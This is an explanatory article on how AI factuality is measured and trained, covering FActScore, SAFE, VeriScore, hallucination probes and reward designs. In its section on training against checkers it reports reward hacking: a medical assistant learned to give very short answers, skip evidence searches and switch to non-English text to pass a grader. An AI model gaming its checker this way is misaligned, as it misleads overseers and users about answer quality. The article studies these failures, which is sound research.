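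In *LaMDA*, Google's blog post about the model, Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) add that the groundedness test was designed to be especially difficult, so 73.2% may understate how well the model did in ordinary conversation. The researchers did not study how the raters disagreed or report inter-annotator agreement for groundedness.

### Mount Everest and unreliable sources

In a separate test, LaMDA played Mount Everest and taught people about the mountain. Its only preparation was an opening message in which it introduced itself as Mount Everest. Workers rated 65% of its replies as helpful, compared with 18% for the pre-trained model in the same role. However, about 30% of LaMDA's replies contained facts that the workers could not attribute to a known source.

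Some of the details LaMDA gave were correct, though a quick check might mark them wrong. In one conversation, it said Edmund Hillary was 33 when he first reached the summit of Everest in 1953. Hillary was born in 1919, so an annotator who only subtracts the years gets 34, but he made the climb in May, before his 34th birthday in July.

LaMDA sometimes gave wrong answers even when it linked to a source. When a user asked how many apples remain if you have 184,624 and give away 18,371, it answered 6, instead of 166,253, and linked to a homework help site. It also wrongly told a user that the film "The Queen" displays the fashion designer Alexander McQueen's designs throughout.

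Thoppilan and colleagues warn that a reply can be faithful to its source and still be false. A link lets the user judge the source. Revision can also replace a true detail with a false one. For example, RARR changed a correct statement that the series "In the Heat of the Night" had aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992 because it found a page about watching the show on MeTV, a channel that broadcast only reruns, much later.

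The wording of a query also affects which sources a search returns. Gao and colleagues entered a sentence claiming that California produces the most peaches in the United States, and found an article that supported it. The neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" led to a newer article that named South Carolina.

### Fewer annotators and stubborn drafts

Later systems needed far fewer human examples. RARR's language model learned to write its questions from a prompt with six demonstrations. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's Gemma models to write a query next to each statistic they generate. The query looks up the figure in Data Commons, a collection of public statistics, so the user can compare the two numbers. A larger model wrote the queries for about 400 training examples, and the researchers corrected them by hand.

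A model that drafts first may stick to a wrong draft. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested this with four recent open models in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* They put a model's own wrong answer into the conversation as an earlier reply and supplied passages containing the right answer. When the wrong answer was confidently worded, Nvidia's Nemotron was 16.1 percentage points less accurate than when it had the same passages and no earlier answer. The other three models lost at most 2 points.

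In tests where the models had to search for themselves, the researchers placed the right page at the top of the first search results for Nemotron and another model, Qwen3.5. The models still opened a source with the decisive evidence in fewer than half of the runs. When the researchers put the decisive passage directly into Nemotron's input, the model kept searching in 19 of 51 runs until it reached the limit of 20 rounds, and gave no answer.

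## Automatic fact-checkers that search the web

LaMDA's workers looked up each claim by hand. This is slow even for a chat reply of one or two sentences, and current assistants often write answers with dozens of facts. Researchers have therefore automated this work with a language model, which splits an answer into single facts, looks for evidence on each one and judges whether it is correct.

### One sentence, five facts

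In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had three AI systems write biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant model, split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each. Annotators corrected these lists, and other annotators then labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant.

In the invented sentence "Marie Curie was a physicist who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1905 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911," only the first year is wrong. She won the physics prize in 1903.

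| Fact after splitting | Verdict |
|---|---|
| She was a physicist. | supported |
| She won the Nobel Prize in Physics. | supported |
| She won it in 1905. | not supported |
| She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. | supported |
| She won it in 1911. | supported |

The sentence scores 4/5, or 80%. The 2020 annotators would have given it zero for correctness, the same as a sentence with five wrong facts. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

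A model's FActScore is the average of this share over all the prompts it answers:

score of one answer = supported facts / all facts in the answer

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

Every fact has the same weight, so the score depends on how finely the software splits the text. If it kept each prize and its year together, the Curie sentence would have three facts and score 67%. Trivial facts can also make an error count for less. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives an example of a later checker splitting a description of Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, including the claim that Longwood House is a place.

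Checking a biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also automated the verdicts. Their software retrieves passages from the person's Wikipedia article and has a language model judge whether the fact is true. For each of the three systems, the best version came within 2 percentage points of the human score, but its verdicts on individual facts were much less reliable. On ChatGPT's biographies, a version built on a Llama model estimated the score almost exactly, at 58.7%, but its F1 for finding unsupported facts was only 70.5%. A version that used ChatGPT as the judge had a better F1, 80.2%, but put the score at 65.1%. The Llama version's score was closer because its mistakes went in both directions and cancelled out, which doesn't help someone checking a particular date.

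### How SAFE checks a fact

Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the Wikipedia article with Google searches. They called their checker SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) and described it in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). For the third fact about Curie, it would work like this:

1. Split the answer. One of the resulting facts is "She won it in 1905."
2. Make the fact self-contained: "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1905." Without this step, a search would have nothing to go on.
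3. Check whether the fact is relevant to the user's question, and discard it if not.
4. Search. The model writes a query, gets Google results and writes another query, five times by default.
5. Decide whether the results support the fact. They give 1903, so the verdict is "not supported".

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found that without running steps in parallel, SAFE took almost 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per biography.

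Song and colleagues found problems with SAFE's first three steps. It extracts everything, including opinions and personal remarks, and its relevance check sometimes discards facts worth checking. Their checker, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims and uses the neighbouring sentences to resolve pronouns as it extracts them. Human raters preferred SAFE's list of claims to VeriScore's in only 26 of 360 comparisons.

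Song and colleagues also had people compare 320 claims with Google results, which supported 55% of them. The results contradicted only nine claims (2.8%) and were inconclusive for the rest, which DialFact's annotators would have labelled "not enough information". VeriScore counts contradicted and inconclusive claims together, so its error rate mostly reflects statements for which a search found no support.

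### F1@K: rewarding length as well as accuracy

A model can get a perfect FActScore by writing one safe sentence. SAFE's developers therefore added a measure of how much an answer says. Let S be the number of supported facts, N the number of all facts in the answer, and K the number of supported facts that a full answer should have:

precision P = S / N

recall R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

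Compare a short answer with 10 facts, all supported, and a long one with 80 facts, of which 60 are supported and 20 are not:

| K | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 85.7% |
| 64 | 27.0% | 83.3% |
| 178 | 10.6% | 46.5% |

With K = 64, the short answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 10/64, for a score of 27.0%. The long answer scores much higher despite its 20 unsupported facts. With K = 10, the short answer scores higher, so the choice of K determines how many errors a longer answer can contain and still rank first.

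*HalluLens* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision (92.8%) of the models tested on SAFE's questions, but an F1@64 of only 73.5%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0% on F1@64 and 66.4% on F1@178.

A model can also raise its expected F1@K by guessing. As long as S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (N + K), and adding one more fact raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is greater than half the current score. For the short answer with K = 64, this threshold is 13.5%, so adding a birthplace with a one-in-five chance of being right would raise the expected score. Once S reaches K, an extra fact raises the expected score only if its chance of being supported is greater than S / N, the share of facts in the answer that are already supported.

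Longer answers contain a larger share of errors. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, precision fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. To test whether early errors cause later ones, they put an error in the first sentence, such as a wrong date of birth for Harrison Ford, and had the model continue. The rest of the biography was about as accurate as it was without the error (91.2% against 90.8%). They concluded that precision falls mainly because the model uses up the facts it is most reliable on and moves on to ones it is less reliable on.

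F1@K is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) computes it with VeriScore and GPT-5, and sets K to the median number of supported claims in the answers of all the models it compares.

### Did SAFE beat human annotators?

According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE's developers compared it with human labels on about 16,000 facts, and it agreed with them 72% of the time. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. If that sample is typical, SAFE was right and the human label wrong for about 21% of all the facts (0.28 × 0.76). The developers called SAFE's performance superhuman.

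Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI claims, was probably too harsh on the annotators when he suggested that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. Song and colleagues point out that SAFE's developers evaluated it only on FActScore's biographies, so the human labels came from FActScore. For that dataset, Min and colleagues hired freelancers who listed fact-checking as their expertise, paid them $15 to $25 an hour and gave them a two-hour qualification test. When two of them labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the system that wrote it.

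A better objection is that these annotators were told to use only the English Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web. If a fact was true but missing from Wikipedia, "not supported" was the correct label under their instructions, yet SAFE could still be judged right by finding support on another website. To see how often this happens, Min and colleagues took 30 facts about little-known people that annotators had labelled unsupported, searched the rest of the web, and found support for three. One was the title of a memoir by the campaigner Hibo Wardere, which was listed on Google Books but not in Wikipedia.

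Three out of 30 is too few to explain most of SAFE's wins, although the sample covered only ChatGPT's statements about obscure people. Annotators also made plain mistakes. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's facts that were labelled unsupported and judged three of the labels to be wrong, usually because the information was in a different Wikipedia article. So SAFE may well have been more accurate than the labels, but the comparison does not show that it was more accurate than people with the same search engine.

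Zhao, Liu and colleagues came closer to a fair test. Three annotators with full internet access labelled 786 facts from the biographies, with a kappa of 0.77, and the majority label was taken as correct. SAFE agreed with that label on 84.5% of the facts. FActScore's automatic checker, which uses only one Wikipedia article, agreed on 70.0%. The researchers' own checker, BAFE, reached 89.3%. It searches Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search if it finds no support there. The researchers suggest that short search snippets often lack context, and that SAFE's extra searches mostly return duplicates or distracting pages.

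The sources a fact-checker may use can change which model scores best. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) rechecked biographies against only the subject's Wikipedia article, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that produce long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed.

### Confident wording and missed errors

People given a search engine do not necessarily use it well. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and marked whether each response contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rate.

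| Style | Factual errors found by crowd workers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported fewer errors when the wording was more confident, but the researchers found no such decline. The researchers' figures cover only about 60 responses per style, so they don't establish that assertive responses contain more errors. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be due to chance. Making the language simpler or more complex had no clear effect on the crowd workers' error reports.

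In an earlier part of the study, the workers agreed fairly well on factual errors, at 0.64 on a measure corrected for chance, but factors unrelated to truth influenced their verdicts. They reported more factual errors when the response they saw belonged to a different request, even though they were told to judge facts regardless of the request.

A checker such as SAFE judges "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1905" on its own, with most of the original response's tone removed. Tone therefore probably doesn't affect its verdict, although Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of tone only on people.

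### Tests against experts in 2026

Biographies are easy to check because most facts about a person appear in a single article. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) instead used research reports that AI systems wrote after searching the scientific literature. Its test set has 621 claims from 15 reports in five fields. SAFE, running on GPT-4.1, labelled 55.9% of the claims correctly. The published figures imply that about 60% of the claims were supported, so labelling every claim as supported would have been slightly more accurate.

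SAFE failed mainly on supported claims, recognising only 40.6% of them. The evidence for a scientific claim is often spread across a long paper, and a checker that uses only search snippets tends to label the claim "unsupported" when it finds no matching sentence. The researchers' own agent, DeepFact-Eval, retrieves whole documents and runs follow-up queries on each one. It reached 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5.

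Human experts also struggled when Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check reports on questions from their own fields. Hidden among the claims were 143 with known answers, and the experts got 60.8% of these right. Since 120 of the hidden claims contained planted errors, the experts must have accepted at least 33 false claims. They then reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three AI agents, each stronger than the last, and changed their own labels when the agent's case was better. Their accuracy rose to 90.9%. In the first of these reviews, they switched from a correct answer to the agent's wrong one on only 2.8% of the hidden claims.

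This procedure makes DeepFact-Eval's score harder to interpret. Two of the three agents whose verdicts the experts reviewed were versions of DeepFact-Eval, so the final labels may be biased towards its judgements. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and plan regular expert checks. This bias can't easily explain SAFE's low score, though, since SAFE missed most of the supported claims.

Other tests from 2026 also found that checkers are wrong more often when they reject a claim than when they accept one. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If VeriScore accepts 70 of an answer's 100 claims, these rates imply that about 68 of the accepted claims and 10 or 11 of the rejected ones are correct,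 so the answer's precision is about 78%, not 70%.

*NewsBench* (2026) found the same tendency in an AI judge of news reporting, which had an average F1 of 0.69 across the two labels. However, when reviewers checked the claims it had flagged as false, they considered about 85% of the flags correct or at least defensible. Agreement among the human experts on these claims was low (an alpha of 0.39), so many of the judge's apparent mistakes were on claims that experts themselves disagree about.

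The hardest distinction is still between evidence against a claim and no evidence, which also troubled DialFact's workers. For *LLMpedia* (2026), a human expert reviewed 99 verdicts of an AI judge, 33 for each of three labels. The expert considered only 24 claims refuted, while the totals for "supported" and "insufficient evidence" rose to 37 and 38. These totals are close enough to the judge's for the overall share of true claims to remain usable.

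Newer checkers rely less on fixed steps. *EAVer* (2026) trains a single agent to do the whole fact-check, partly because SAFE and VeriScore check every claim separately and so repeat many searches.

### Flagging single names and dates while the model writes

Even a fast checker can't search until a sentence is finished. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) wanted to flag a wrong name or date as soon as the model produces it. They use "entities" for people, organisations, places, dates and citations, and call an entity "hallucinated" if it is invented or wrong.

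To get labelled examples, the researchers first had several open models write long answers full of specific details. Claude Sonnet 4 with web search then marked each entity in the text and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinated, so they could count a true but obscure date as an error.

The labels were useful but noisy. A human annotator who independently searched the web agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. The researchers also planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

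They then trained a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. When a language model processes a token, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, h. The probe takes this list from a layer near the end and computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. A high p means the token probably belongs to a wrong entity. Calculating p adds almost no computation to generating the token and requires no search.

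In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong, so penalising the probe for giving "born" a low score would teach it to give correct words high scores. Training therefore starts by using every token of an entity and gradually shifts to the one with the highest score, which also counts as the score for the whole entity. A second version of the probe, called LoRA after the technique it uses, also trains small additions to the language model's weights.

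The baselines measure the model's uncertainty. Perplexity and entropy use its token probabilities, while semantic entropy samples several continuations and measures how much their meanings differ. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. AUC is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen wrong entity a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The last column is the share of wrong entities caught in long factual answers when the method also flags 10% of the correct ones.

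| Method | AUC, long factual answers | AUC, medical answers | AUC, trivia | Wrong entities caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 30% |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 65% |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 72% |

The probes did much better than the baselines on long answers, including medical answers, which were not in the training data. Probes trained on one model also worked on text from other models, usually with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The activations therefore contain clearer information about whether a detail is right than the token probabilities do.

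The probes are still not accurate enough to rely on. If 10 of an answer's 100 entities are wrong, the LoRA probe would catch about seven and also flag nine correct ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false alarms. The long-answer results measure agreement with Claude's labels, which contain errors.

Some errors falsely connect real entities, so there is no wrong entity to flag. The 2020 reply that moved Elvis Presley to Nashville is an example. Obeso and colleagues note that their labelling sometimes marks a whole phrase in such cases, but they don't claim to catch these errors reliably. A probe also runs without outside evidence, so it would probably miss a claim that was true in the training data but is now false.

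The researchers tried using the probe to make Llama abstain on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues later used. Whenever a token's score passed a threshold, the software stopped the answer and replaced it with a statement that the model didn't know. Llama's remaining answers were more often right, but reducing errors meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers. With the check that Kalai and colleagues used, GPT-5 lost only about a seventh of its correct answers, but GPT-5 is a much stronger model and had to answer every question twice.

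## Training a model on fact-checking verdicts

Developers can train a model on an automatic checker's verdicts about its own answers. The model writes several answers to the same question, the checker scores the facts in each one, and the developers adjust the model's weights to make the higher-scoring answers more probable.

In preference training, developers collect pairs of answers and train the model to make the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during training, and the training algorithm raises or lowers the probability of each answer based on its score, called a reward. *EvidenceRL* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which preference training on measures such as FActScore worked better than training on human labels.

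Most of the reinforcement learning experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each answer with other answers to the same question. If four answers get rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the average is 0.7, so the algorithm makes the first answer more probable and the last less probable. Researchers usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its original behaviour.

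### Why precision is not enough

The obvious reward is precision, the share of an answer's facts that the checker finds supported. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a study mostly from Meta, argue that a model can raise its precision without becoming more useful. They propose a reward with three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + F) + μ × W

F is the number of supported facts and T is the total number of facts, so the first part is close to precision. The second part rewards detail. W is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. This term is meant to keep answers relevant. The researchers choose the weights λ and μ.

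Suppose a user asks about the life of a little-known botanist and the model writes four answers. The numbers are invented. Of the four, the judge prefers only the full biography to the original model's answer.

| Answer | Supported / all facts | Precision | First part only | Plus relevance (μ = 0.1) | Plus detail (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She was a botanist." | 1/1 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
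| Short biography | 12/12 | 100% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| Full biography with two wrong dates | 28/30 | 93% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| One sentence about her, then general facts about botany | 40/40 | 100% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.35 |

The full biography is probably the most useful answer, but it has the lowest precision. A model trained on precision can learn to state only the few facts it is most sure of, or to change the subject. The researchers added 1 to T to avoid dividing by zero. This also lowers the reward for the one-fact answer, but the short biography still scores higher than the full one. The relevance part of the reward puts the full biography first, but a large weight on detail then puts the botany lecture narrowly ahead again.

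Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw a case like this in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model identified him as an immigration lawyer, said that details about his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

### Meta's results

The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 using about 7,000 questions written by another model. They first fine-tuned Llama on its own most precise answers to 3,000 of the questions, then used the other 4,000 for either preference training or reinforcement learning. They checked the answers with VeriScore, which they sped up from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds.

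The table shows averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers (LongFact, FAVA, AlpacaFact, Biography, Factory-Hard and FactBench-Hard). The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Training | Precision | Supported facts per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
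| Preference training | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision also had the lowest win rate, because it padded its answers with true but less relevant statements. The researchers chose as their main model the version rewarded for precision and relevance but not for detail. Its precision was 23.1 points higher than the original model's, and it stated 23% more supported facts.

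Rewarding precision alone did not shorten the answers here. The number of supported facts rose from 23.5 to 30.0, but relevance fell. Adding 1 to T may have helped keep the answers from getting shorter, since it gives longer answers a slightly higher reward at the same precision.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used the original VeriScore and a different judge for the final tests, so the model is less likely to have merely adapted to the versions used in training. But both versions of VeriScore work on the same principle, and no humans checked the facts. The study also did not measure abstention or abilities such as mathematics.

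### All or nothing

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. A language model compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. Like the 2020 annotators' correctness label, this reward is the same for an answer with one wrong date as for an answer with ten.

This reward treats missing evidence differently from VeriScore. If no page mentions when the botanist moved house, VeriScore counts the date as unsupported, but the binary reward does not penalize it. A response of "I don't know" also gets the full reward.

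The researchers trained two Qwen3 models with each reward. These are the results for the larger one, which has 8 billion parameters:

| Measure | Original | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| Answer quality (AlpacaEval) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten general tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

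The ten general tests include AlpacaEval and tests of mathematics, coding and instruction following. The VeriScore reward in this comparison appears to have had no separate term for relevance, which may explain much of the drop in answer quality.

In biographies, the model trained with the binary reward made 13.6 claims on average instead of 30.0. Most of the claims it dropped were wrong, since the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.6 instead of 8.8).

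The model also learned to abstain, declining to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions, while the published figures imply that correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers made the model guess, it was as accurate as before training, so it had not forgotten the facts.

A binary reward also favours short answers, because every extra fact is another chance to lose the whole reward. When the researchers made the KL penalty too weak, the model started writing very short, uninformative answers. *MARCH* (2026) describes a similarly strict rule that penalises the whole answer if any claim in it doesn't match the documents.

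A later comparison found much smaller gains from both rewards. *Only Say What You Know* describes training five Qwen3 and Llama models with each reward and scoring them with VeriScore and GPT-5. Changes in average precision ranged from −2.0 to +2.4 percentage points, though the two Llama models gave more supported facts. The training questions were different, and researchers may tune other people's methods less than their own, but gains of more than 20 points evidently don't appear in every set-up.

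The same paper's method uses VeriScore's verdicts to train a model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and to base its final answer on the reliable steps. This raised the precision of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters from 60.2% to 70.8%, but lowered its score for the number of supported facts from 79.4% to 73.1%. For long answers, training the model to refuse whole questions more than halved the combined score, because a refusal also leaves out the facts the model would have gotten right.

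### Judging each sentence

In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model (a model that scores answers) to judge each sentence separately, so correct sentences are still rewarded when another sentence in the answer is wrong. Several of the researchers work at Tencent, and the questions came from its search engine.

Annotators labelled 93,322 sentences in two steps. One annotator marked whether the supplied documents supported the sentence. Another, who could use web searches and other references, then judged whether it was true and wrote a short reason. The reward model learned to follow the same steps. In the researchers' example, a document correctly gives 1949 as the year the novel "1984" was published, but the answer mistakenly gives 1949 as the year Orwell wrote it. The researchers date the writing to 1948.

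The reward model was not good at finding errors. Only about 13% of the sentences were wrong, and its F1 for detecting them was 0.34, compared with 0.32 for a model trained only on the final verdicts. It correctly picked the worst of about four answers to a question 37% of the time.

It still helped in training. The researchers used it to train Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, either alone or together with a second reward model that judged usefulness. GPT-4.1 then counted the answers without any errors:

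| Reward | 94 difficult search questions | 100 questions from a public dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48 | 66 |
| Usefulness only | 53 | 76 |
| Correctness only | 50 | 84 |
| Both | 59 | 86 |

The gain on the public dataset is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain on the difficult questions could be. GPT-4.1 also preferred the answers of the model trained with both rewards to the original model's, by 43 to 20 on the difficult questions and 85 to 3 on the public ones. The main results don't cover abstention or unrelated abilities.

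### Paying for what an answer leaves out

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly what models omit. The researchers, from Peking University and Xiaomi, had language models write a checklist of key points for each question, then trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on different rewards. An answer counts as fully supported only if none of its sentences is unsupported or contradicted.

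| Reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist coverage (0 to 1) | Factual sentences per answer | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 0.46 | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Full support only | 41.2% | 0.33 | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.55 | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Support, checklist and relevance | 27.3% | 0.50 | 24.9 | 29.2% |

Rewarding a model only for factual support nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the model covered fewer key points and became worse at creative writing, where factual support hardly matters. In a second model, the number of factual sentences fell from 19.4 to 8.6 despite a penalty for very short answers. The combined reward improved every measure in the table over the original model, but most of the gain in support was lost.

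None of these rewards made up for missing knowledge. When Qwen3 wrote biographies without documents, fewer than 1% of its answers were fully supported, whichever reward it was trained with.

### Setting the price of "I don't know"

The binary scheme always gives "I don't know" the full reward, so a model could get a perfect score by refusing every question, and only the KL penalty discourages this. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) instead bases the reward for refusing on the question's difficulty. If p is the model's estimated chance of answering correctly, the basic reward for refusing is 1 − p. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, so attempting an answer earns p on average, which is more than the reward for refusing when p is above 0.5.

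The method also lowers the reward for refusing when the model refuses too often across a batch of questions. If its chances of refusing four questions are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected refusal rate is their average, 50%.

### Learning to satisfy the checker

The main objection to all these methods is that a model may learn to satisfy the checker instead of to be right, which researchers call reward hacking. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a medical assistant trained with GPT-4o-mini as the checker. The model first learned to give extremely short answers. When the researchers blocked one shortcut, it found another. It stopped searching for evidence, and later wrote in languages other than English, which the checker's English-only instructions did not cover.

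The model trained with this checker had 86.1% of its claims counted as supported, compared with 54.0% for a model trained with a smaller, specialised checker. But the first model's answers were slightly less similar to doctors' answers (0.591 against 0.600). This difference is tiny, and similarity doesn't measure truth, so the shortcuts are stronger evidence than the scores.

A better grader reduces the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two graders with a panel of reference models on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel 76% to 82% of the time, and during training the scores it gave rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92% of the time, and its scores stayed close to the panel's. Even so, when it gave credit for something new during training, it was wrong 15% to 28% of the time.

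By contrast, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training can tolerate many random errors in the verdicts. They trained models to write code, which a program can test exactly, and reversed some of the verdicts. Reversing all the verdicts on a question 20% of the time lowered the final score by less than one percentage point, though given the uncertainty, the true loss could be almost three points.

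Random errors do little damage because they partly cancel out. If the checker reverses all its verdicts on a question with probability e, the average training signal is (1 − 2e) times the correct one. With e = 0.2, the signal is 60% as strong but still points in the right direction. If a checker makes the same mistake every time, its errors don't cancel. Plesner and colleagues did not simulate this case. When they replaced the exact tests with a language model's judgement, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.704 with a small model and to 0.871 with a larger one.

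It may also matter whether a checker errs by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting right ones. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training a model on deliberately flawed checkers while an exact checker also scored every answer. In every repeat, the model trained with one lenient checker scored worse on the exact check than a model trained on exact rewards, and the difference was statistically significant in most repeats. The model exploited a second lenient checker even more.

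VeriScore's rejections are wrong far more often than its acceptances, so a model trained on its verdicts is more likely to learn to leave out obscure truths than to state falsehoods. The binary reward is more lenient. A false detail passes if no retrieved page contradicts it, so a model could learn to prefer details that nobody can check. However, VeriScore's acceptances could also become less reliable once a model has learned which false claims pass.

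Checking a sample of answers during training would reveal this. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model's reward rose while its correctness fell, until a correction based on such checks reversed the trend. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues say that human checking was too expensive for their study. But at FActScore's price of about $4 per biography, checking 500 answers would cost about $2,000.

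## HalluHard: factual errors in the assistants of 2026

Many older tests of factual accuracy have become too easy for current assistants. GPT-5 with web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA's short questions correctly. Even without search, the GPT-5 models can reach an error rate of about 1% on LongFact, the set of questions SAFE's developers published. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *HalluHard* as a reason for building a harder test, on which the best system they tried still failed about 30% of the time.

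### Questions that need obscure details

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question asks whether a witness may testify about a defendant's travel plans. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half of which have only 5 to 30 citations. The medical questions come from published guidelines, such as those of the British institute NICE.

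After the assistant's first answer, another language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, each based on the conversation so far, so each conversation has three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

For programming, the researchers count a whole answer as wrong if it tells the user to install even one nonexistent package, or uses even one nonexistent import, function or option. In the other three domains, they judge each claim separately.

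### Following the citation

Software checks each claim in four steps:

1. A language model extracts claims that come with a citation. Under the published instructions for legal answers, it skips sources that the answer only lists, as well as expressions of uncertainty.
2. A second step searches the web, up to five times, and stops when it has enough evidence.
3. The software downloads the most promising pages and PDFs and selects the relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
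4. The judge, GPT-5-mini, decides whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

In this test, "hallucination" therefore means a claim that its cited source doesn't support, or a claim with a faulty citation. The claim may still be true. For legal answers, every detail of the citation has to match. If an answer dated the Supreme Court decision in *Brown v. Board of Education* to 1955 instead of 1954, the claim would fail even if it described the ruling correctly. The test doesn't count false statements that have no citation.

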